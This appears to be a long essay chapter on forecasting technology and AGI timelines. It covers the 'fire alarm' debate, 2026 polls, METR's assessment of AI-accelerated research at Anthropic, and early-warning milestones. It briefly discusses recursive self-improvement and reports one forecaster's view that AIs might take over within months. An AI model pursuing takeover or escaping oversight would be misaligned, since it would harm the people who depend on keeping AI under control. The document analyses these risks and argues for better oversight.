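Energy researchers have made a fairer comparison, with experts and formulas forecasting the same quantities. Jing Meng of University College London and three colleagues, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. The experts had given ranges of likely costs in surveys. The formulas used only past data. Some assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, which is called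 Moore's law. Others used Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (units made so far)^−b

If b is 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, and ten doublings cut it by almost 90%.

In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But in five of the six cases, both the experts and the formulas overestimated costs. The researchers think this happened because new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which no formula based on past data could anticipate. They also warn against applying the result to every technology, since they studied only six related ones and forecasts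 of at most ten years.

Experts may be more useful if they describe a technology instead of forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a review, describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Researchers then use the cost history of similar technologies to turn the ratings into a cost forecast. In a check against onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. In a loose parallel from fission, Compton's committee estimated the energy of a bomb much better than the cost of the plants.

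### Where the evidence agrees and what eight cases can support

The case histories and the larger studies agree that measured trends help predict dates, which fits how well scale did among the six explanations. They also agree that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Fye and colleagues found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while numerical methods were best at timing. The Wrights, Bhabha's successors in fusion and the founders of AI all had better grounds for believing their goal was possible than for the dates they gave.

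In the large collections of forecasts, computing is among the easiest fields to predict, yet some of the worst dates in the table, both too early and too late, were for AI. This is probably because the easy forecasts were about quantities with long, smooth records, such as speed and cost. Simon, Hut and the Olympiad forecasters had to guess which mental ability a given amount of progress would bring.

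Mullins's comparison and the cases also differ on expert judgment. Expert opinion scored below a random guess in the comparison, but Compton's committee of experts produced two of the three most accurate dates among the cases. The committee had recent measurements, answered a narrow question about one project, and said what its dates depended on, whereas the 1964 panel forecast topics ranging from weather prediction to intelligent machines. "Expert opinion" is probably too broad a category for either result to show how much to trust it.

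Eight technologies are too few to rank the explanations. The evidence for scale depends heavily on the four bomb forecasts. If scale had nothing to do with accuracy, a split as lopsided as 5 of 8 against 1 of 10 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Without the bomb forecasts, the split is 2 of 4 against 1 of 10, and one that lopsided would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Testing six explanations also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to fit by chance.

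A few cases can still disprove a simple rule. Waymo had a working technology, ample money and the leading team, but its predicted date was off by more than a factor of two, so those advantages do not guarantee an accurate forecast. Expertise and being close to success do not guarantee one either, since Wilbur Wright knew more about flight than anyone alive and was two years from achieving it when he guessed it was fifty years away.

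## Whether any AI milestone could settle the argument

In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He meant that no milestone short of a working AGI will make everyone agree that AGI is close, so people who wait for one before preparing will probably wait until it is too late. He relied partly on the history of flight and fission, which supports his argument less than he thought. Public opinion in 2026 also looks different from what he expected, though experts still disagree as much as he predicted.

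### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room while smoke poured in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

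If each student in a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − 0.25³ = 98%

The actual figure was three groups in eight, or 38%.

In Yudkowsky's explanation, nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm creates *common knowledge*: everyone knows the alarm is ringing, knows that the others know, and so on. Anyone can then leave without embarrassment. Most alarms are false, and Yudkowsky thought smoke under a door was better evidence of fire, but an alarm can empty a building when smoke doesn't.

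He then argued that AI will never produce such a signal. Even insiders have misjudged what was near, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901 and Fermi in 1939, and people outside the leading project know less than insiders do. Researchers also judge the remaining work by how hard it feels with their current tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. At one conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers who thought AGI was far away to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, only two tentatively answered.

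Finally, people can explain away any achievement. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the impressive tasks AI masters first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Each success might mean AI has advanced a lot or that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was better evidence of general progress than Deep Blue, but he accepted that others could reasonably say Go had turned out to be easy.

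An example with invented numbers shows how a milestone can create disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Two observers both give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. Both think an AI would have a 90% chance of reaching a certain milestone by now if AGI were that close. They disagree only about the chance that a narrow trick would reach it if AGI were far away. The first observer says 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9, and the second says 60%, which gives 1.5. After an AI reaches the milestone, both update correctly, but the first observer's odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%, and the second's rise to only 1.5 to 4, or 27%.

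### What the smoke experiment supports

Eight groups is a small sample, and later research complicates the result. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which having other people present did not discourage bystanders from intervening in violent or dangerous emergencies, and sometimes encouraged them. In security camera footage of public violence from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. These findings don't necessarily contradict the smoke experiment, because an attack in the street is much less ambiguous than vapor from a vent. Signs of approaching AGI are also ambiguous, so they are more like the vapor than the attack.

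It is less clear that embarrassment kept the students in their seats. Those who did nothing said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Some thought it was steam or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though the others couldn't see them. Latané and Darley suspected that people take one another's calm as a sign of no danger.

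This matters for AI because the two explanations call for different remedies. People who are hiding their fear only need permission to act, which even a weak signal can give them, whereas those who sincerely believe nothing is wrong need better evidence.

### What the history supports

Wilbur Wright and Fermi are reasonable examples of insiders who misjudged how close a breakthrough was, though both remarks come from later recollections. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but admitted he had lost the source.

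He claimed more broadly that people can rarely predict the timing of a major technology with confidence more than a year or two ahead. The American report of November 1941, which correctly predicted a bomb in three to four years, is a clear exception. Four of the six accurate forecasts in the comparison of cases were for events more than two years away.

Yudkowsky reasonably replies that nobody at the time could tell which forecasts to believe. A reader in 2007 could have found both Hsu's accurate forecast for Go and Hut's estimate of a century or more. The 1941 report was easier to trust, but it was secret, so only a few officials could use it to plan, and it could not create common knowledge among anyone else.

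Public milestones have settled narrower arguments, such as whether to build tokamaks and whether to use neural networks for image recognition. But those arguments were about which method to use, while Yudkowsky was asking when a technology would arrive.

### Acting without an alarm

Grace (2021), who also led the AI Impacts surveys, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but doubted that even real fire alarms work as he described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person sitting with calm actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left quickly when someone in a vest told them to. The researchers never published the rerun, so it is little more than an anecdote. But Grace concluded that alarms work in several ways, including waking people and letting an authority decide for everyone. An alarm also gives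 a worried person something to point to besides their own judgment.

She thinks people usually respond to danger by gradually raising the level of concern. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next one less embarrassing. Her examples of concern without a clear alarm include:

- **The ozone layer.** In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain industrial gases were destroying ozone, and several countries banned them. Smaller groups had been worried and investigating before that.
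- **Recombinant DNA.** Concern spread from a few biologists until it led to the Asilomar meeting.
- **Covid.** Concern rose and fell in waves, and people judged one another for being too cautious as well as for not being cautious enough.
- **Climate change.** Different people treat different events as the alarm, and none has persuaded everyone.

Even Hiroshima, the event on her list that came closest to an alarm, did not bring immediate agreement on how to respond. Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

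These examples show that people can become concerned and act on ambiguous evidence, but they give less reason to think that people will act in time. The biologists of 1974 could stop the experiments they feared by not doing them, while the much larger and more expensive response to climate change has divided people politically. Grace admitted in a footnote that she expected coordinated action on AI to come too late.

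Yudkowsky could therefore accept most of Grace's history and say that the lack of alarms for other dangers is also bad news. They disagree in practice about what people should do without an alarm. Yudkowsky thinks they should start work now. Grace thinks they should keep weighing the evidence while correcting for social pressure to seem relaxed, and that the absence of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act.

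### The view that AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) reject an assumption behind the whole debate, that something important happens when AI reaches a certain level of ability. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and its use changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

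Their main argument is that new technologies are adopted slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments had to write laws. They expect AI to take decades too, so an announcement that a company had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

They also think better wording can't fix the problems with definitions of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 definition, which required AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the economy as much as the AI. A test score can be measured in a laboratory, but a system can pass the test and still be of little use. They imagine a more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, that could beat any person at chess by downloading a chess program. It might satisfy some definitions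 of AGI while failing at many ordinary jobs. People who tried o3 itself disagreed about whether it was AGI.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. On 27 April 2026, the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to *Why there is no AGI* by the newsletter writer natlikethat. When the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI said later that year that AGI had arrived, declaring it no longer affected Microsoft's rights.

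The slow spread of driverless cars since 2007 also fits this view. But the argument from slow adoption has at least three weaknesses.

The speed of adoption may depend on how capable the AI is. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that AI would often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations, which takes time. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked what would happen if AI became better at applying what it learned in areas where data is easy to collect to other areas. A system that needed little practice in each new job could spread much faster than electricity did. Because no past technology could learn a job, the history of their adoption can't settle this question.

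Some effects also don't require wide adoption. In 2026, unreleased AI models found weaknesses in encryption that mattered even though nobody outside the companies had adopted those models. The same could be true of a weapon design or a cyberattack. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that ability differs from power, and that people can choose not to let AI act without oversight. This is true, but safety then depends on every developer requiring oversight, and a milestone could still matter as a warning that this choice had become urgent.

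Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the last weakness in their argument. If AI systems could improve their own successors without limit, some effects might arrive suddenly even while most of the economy adapted slowly. They doubt that this will happen, because AI research also depends on computing power, money and data from the real world. But they say they could be wrong and that early warning systems for such self-improvement are important. So they accept that one kind of AI milestone would matter, although they don't call it AGI.

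### Claims that the outcome is inevitable

Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of electricity, while Yudkowsky draws on the history of the atomic bomb. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that such choices of historical example cause much of the disagreement about AI. They say that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mostly about how technology changes over time, and much less about technical facts.

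The belief in an inevitable transformation predates computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a general law of accelerating progress on the rate at which coal production doubled. Five years later he predicted that by 2025 at the latest the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 1983 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote that a similar turning point was certain, though nobody could predict what would cause it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later conceded that each technology eventually stops improving, but argued that new ones take over and keep overall progress exponential. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

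The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more cautious version of this argument, which depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible. Fisher and Severini think even cautious writers sometimes slip back into treating the outcome as settled. They also warn that a belief in inevitability encourages companies and countries to race, since they all want to be first to achieve something they believe will happen anyway.

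The histories of the atomic bomb and fusion power support their objection, because the timing of both depended on spending decisions that governments had not yet made. But AGI could still be likely, or near, even if the argument that it is inevitable is poor.

Fisher and Severini probably also understate how much technical evidence matters. Surveyed researchers' median date for human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and their philosophies of history probably did not change that quickly. Still, Fisher and Severini's account helps explain why Hinton and LeCun could look at the same language models and reach opposite conclusions, since one more data point on a trend won't settle a disagreement about whether trends usually continue.

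### Public opinion in 2026

Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that until very near the end, people would still feel it was too early, and slightly foolish, to worry about AGI. He expected any general panic to arise by coincidence, perhaps from a Hollywood film, and to be about fairly trivial dangers.

Worry about AI is now common in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026)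 reports a Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity.

The exact percentages depend on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, though many people choose a middle answer when they can. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. A person can also be "concerned" about a danger they think is very unlikely, so Quinnipiac's 73% is not the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

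These results count against Yudkowsky's prediction about embarrassment. Someone who says that AI might escape human control now agrees with a large part of the public and some of the people building it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that even leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so their worries are not limited to trivial dangers. The concern seems to have grown gradually, as Grace's account suggests, and no single milestone clearly caused it.

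The prediction hasn't completely failed, though. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived, so widespread worry in 2026 would fit his view if AGI is close. No one can judge that part of the prediction until AGI arrives.

His prediction that experts would keep disagreeing has held up well. In 2026 some industry leaders said AGI already existed, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put it decades away. Many people have changed their predicted dates for AGI after nine years of milestones, but there is still no agreement.

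### Concern and common knowledge

Wide concern can exist without common knowledge. Everyone in the smoke-filled room might be worried and still think the others are calm. Polls can reduce this problem by showing people that their worry is normal, as when they read that 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast. But the headline results show only what people believe themselves. To find out how widely people know that others share their concern, a survey would have to ask what they think others believe.

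Americans also don't agree on what to do. A fire alarm works partly because everyone knows the right response is to leave. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which leaves open how much to slow it and who should enforce the limit. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

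Concern also varies between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. A government that wants to slow down may therefore doubt that other governments feel the same pressure. Common knowledge among its own citizens would not be enough to make a country slow down if it thinks it is in a race.

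Grace's most practical suggestion was that people can build an alarm for AI, just as they build fire alarms. Someone has to choose a measurable AI result in advance, persuade the relevant authorities that it matters, and agree with them on what precautions will follow. The authorities would then make the difficult judgment before anyone was under pressure to look calm. Most Americans already support safety standards for AI companies, but that doesn't determine which result should trigger action or what action to take.

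## Automated AI research as a signal

AI that speeds up AI research is one candidate for such an alarm. An AI that could do the work of AI researchers might help build a better AI, which could do the work faster still, so every later milestone might come sooner. I. J. Good described this process in the 1960s and called it an *intelligence explosion*. This milestone would be both evidence of rapid progress and a cause of it. Deep Blue's victory at chess, by contrast, did not make the next AI program any easier to build.

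Automated AI research may have begun. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for this.

### What the speed-up depends on

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months. Whether that happens depends partly on how quickly researchers run out of easy ideas.

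Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but each improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine months, and the total never exceeds four years however many generations follow. If each improvement instead takes three times as much work as the last, each generation takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

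Computing power is another limit, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

With the same computers, ten times as much labor makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would take about 66 times as much labor.

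Even this may be too optimistic, since the formula assumes that more labor always helps. If an experiment takes two months to run, a thousand AI researchers have to wait two months for the result. Similarly, if a researcher spends half the day writing code, an AI that writes it instantly can at most double that person's output.

### What researchers said would change their minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

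The interviewers asked which milestones would suggest that progress was about to accelerate, or what evidence would change the interviewee's view. Twenty-two interviews covered this.

| Milestone | Times named |
|---|---|
| Better coding, including work on longer tasks | 8 |
| A first demonstration, such as a new algorithm or a model trained without human help | 5 |
| Companies no longer need human researchers | 3 |
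| AI makes researchers far more productive, for example ten times | 3 |
| Companies keep their best models for their own use | 2 |

Some respondents gave specific answers. One professor wanted to see an AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A nonprofit researcher suggested an AI that could train a seven-billion-parameter model almost entirely by itself, even if it often failed. Someone at a leading company would look for a model whose workings nobody could understand.

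The most popular milestone is also the easiest for outsiders to observe, but it may come well before full automation. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. Computing power came up as a limit in eleven interviews and a shortage of data in five.

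Interviewees at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Both are plausible explanations for the disagreement, and the interviews provide no way to distinguish between them.

The sample was small and not random. The researchers invited 182 people, 14% of whom agreed, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The counts show which milestones informed people think of, but not how common each opinion is in the field.

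### How METR measures time horizon

Several participants wanted to watch a particular number, METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, based on more than a hundred software tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the steps:

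1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and h is eight hours, the model's 80% horizon is only two hours and its 90% horizon is 53 minutes. A headline about eight-hour tasks can therefore describe a system that people could trust alone for less than an hour.

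In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put the 50% horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (about 3.3-fold growth a year). In 2026 METR added longer tasks and found much faster growth since 2024. On recent data, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Early that year the best model had an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes. At tenfold a year, it would have reached six or seven hours by November.

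One company researcher told Field and colleagues that with a trend like this "you can put it on a calendar". He thought a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away, which would mean spring 2027 if each doubling took four months, as he assumed, or summer 2028 at the older rate of seven months.

The measure covers only software tasks with a clear test of success, whereas AI research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train on the results. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

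AI's performance on work inside the companies also looks less impressive than the trend suggests. Some forecasters estimate the newest models' horizons from their scores on other tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An estimated horizon of 33 hours would therefore correspond to about one hour of real work at OpenAI. Differences in how the companies timed and graded the work may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

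The measurements are also becoming less reliable as the models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, its horizon is longer than the longest tasks, so the estimate from the fitted curve becomes a guess. Adding tasks that take weeks is slow because people have to do them first.

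### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A more direct approach is to measure how much faster people work with AI. METR tried this from February to June 2025 with experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers took about 20% longer with AI (METR, 2026), but afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

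METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused probably gained the most from AI, so METR thinks the new data understate the benefit and don't give a reliable figure. The refusals are weak evidence that the tools had improved, though the developers in the first trial had also liked tools that slowed them down.

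AI companies have relied on their employees' impressions. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence for that conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

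### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined this possibility at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

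METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

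The result depends on which models they counted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than its competitors do.

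METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On its central estimate, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that computing power for experiments is separate, and that a company has good reason to give its researchers more of it when they become more productive. If labor and computing power grew by the same factor, computing power would account for 45% of the growth under his formula. He puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, but he infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it.

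*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws a more dramatic conclusion. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She calculates that software must improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, because software is only one source of it. If labor and experiments matter equally, this requires four to nine times as much labor, the square of the software speedup. She raises the estimate to about ten times to account for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up.

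Anthropic's staff reported a figure of about twelve. Its agreement with Cotra's estimate is weaker support than it looks, because her estimate is very uncertain and the 2025 trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. Developers in that trial overrated AI by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce twelve to eight, which would still be a very large change, but nobody knows how large the error is at Anthropic.

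METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

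According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this conclusion largely on trust, whereas the British physicists who measured the temperature of the Soviet tokamak in 1969 could publish the measurement itself.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized redactions. Anthropic had interests at stake too, because it was about to go public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic's chief executive had called on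 the industry in September to slow down.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic had set a threshold for this milestone in advance, as quantum physicists did for error correction. In Cotra's summary of the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes *or expects* progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

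In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

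Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Including expected progress in the definition is sensible if the aim is to prepare early. But it makes the threshold much harder for outsiders to check than the quantum error threshold, because they would need Anthropic's private forecasts. METR's estimate is also too uncertain to show whether the true figure is just above or below two. The company had to make a judgment, and it could reasonably have made the same one some months earlier.

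### How far forecasters moved

The assessment changed some forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's report, all of them expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, an AI speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November had less than a 4% chance.

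Paul Christiano, who in 2021 had expected fairly smooth progress, also changed his view. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thought AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power cancels out any gain in labor, but it doesn't rule out a shortage later. Davidson is still unsure whether an intelligence explosion would happen, though he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without one.

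Others changed their forecasts less. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since employees of the leading companies had been saying for months that research was speeding up. But a company seeking investors might say this whether or not it was true, so there was good reason to discount their claims. METR's verdict was more credible because it came from people who had seen the data and had less to gain.

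### Whether outsiders would see it in time

The older cases give little reason for confidence either for or against a 2027 date for automated research. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle it was for fusion, since Anthropic's share sale could be the largest ever. But the remaining steps are only partly known, and nobody can say what test score would show that an AI has good judgment about research. Six of the earlier forecasts had funding but no list of steps. Their ratios of actual to forecast time ran from 0.2 to more than 3, and only General Motors' date for driverless cars was accurate. For a one-year forecast, that range means a wait of ten weeks to more than three years. Six famous cases are a poor sample, but they don't support planning around a single year.

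The closest parallel to METR is Arthur Compton's 1941 committee, which reviewed atomic bomb research without running it and predicted its timeline well. METR had similar access but published no forecast of future models.

Outsiders learned late that research at Anthropic was accelerating. If the July models had crossed the threshold, almost four months passed before the public heard that they might have. With research moving twice as fast, that delay equals nearly eight months of progress at the old speed, and it would matter more if the pace rose again. The public found out only because Anthropic invited METR in. Another company could reach the same point without telling anyone. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected public release.

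Outsiders would therefore probably see a gradual speed-up at cooperating companies some months after it began. They might not see full automation until its products appeared.

Better access could shorten the delay. Evaluators would need a right of access that doesn't depend on staying on good terms with the company, and they would need to measure unreleased models at every leading developer on a fixed schedule. They would also need to know how each company divides its computing power between training, experiments and serving customers, which would help settle Tadepalli's objection. METR had planned to check how much of Anthropic's computing power went to safety and how much to improving its models, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through.

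A trial inside a company would be more informative than any survey. One interview participant said the most useful thing anyone could do is directly measure how much researchers at the leading companies gain from AI. To avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial, a company could withhold only its newest model from randomly chosen projects and let people keep their older tools. This would measure the gain from one model to the next, which is the gain that matters for whether AI progress is driving further progress.

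Redactions are a harder problem, because Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable. Officials could read the evidence in confidence, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena it. A government could then act on the evidence but, as with the secret report of 1941, could not show the public or other countries why action was necessary.

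## Mathematics, reasoning tests and paid work as signals

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence on automated AI research, because it belongs to the companies doing the research. But anyone can check a published proof, and independent organizations can test AI models on puzzles or paid work. A warning the public can verify is more likely to come from these areas.

### Canaries chosen in advance

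In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a list of warning signs of human-level AI in *MIT Technology Review*. He called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners carried to detect poisonous gas. Etzioni, who was skeptical of the dangers of AI, argued that the canaries would collapse well before human-level AI arrived, leaving ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum summary from that week, lists four canaries.

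| Canary | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | partly met: AI does much of the work of AI research, but still needs people for the most important parts |
| Fully self-driving cars | met on the streets of some cities |
| AI doctors | partly met: in Utah an AI can prescribe acne treatments, under a doctor's supervision |
| Limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas | met by 2019 |

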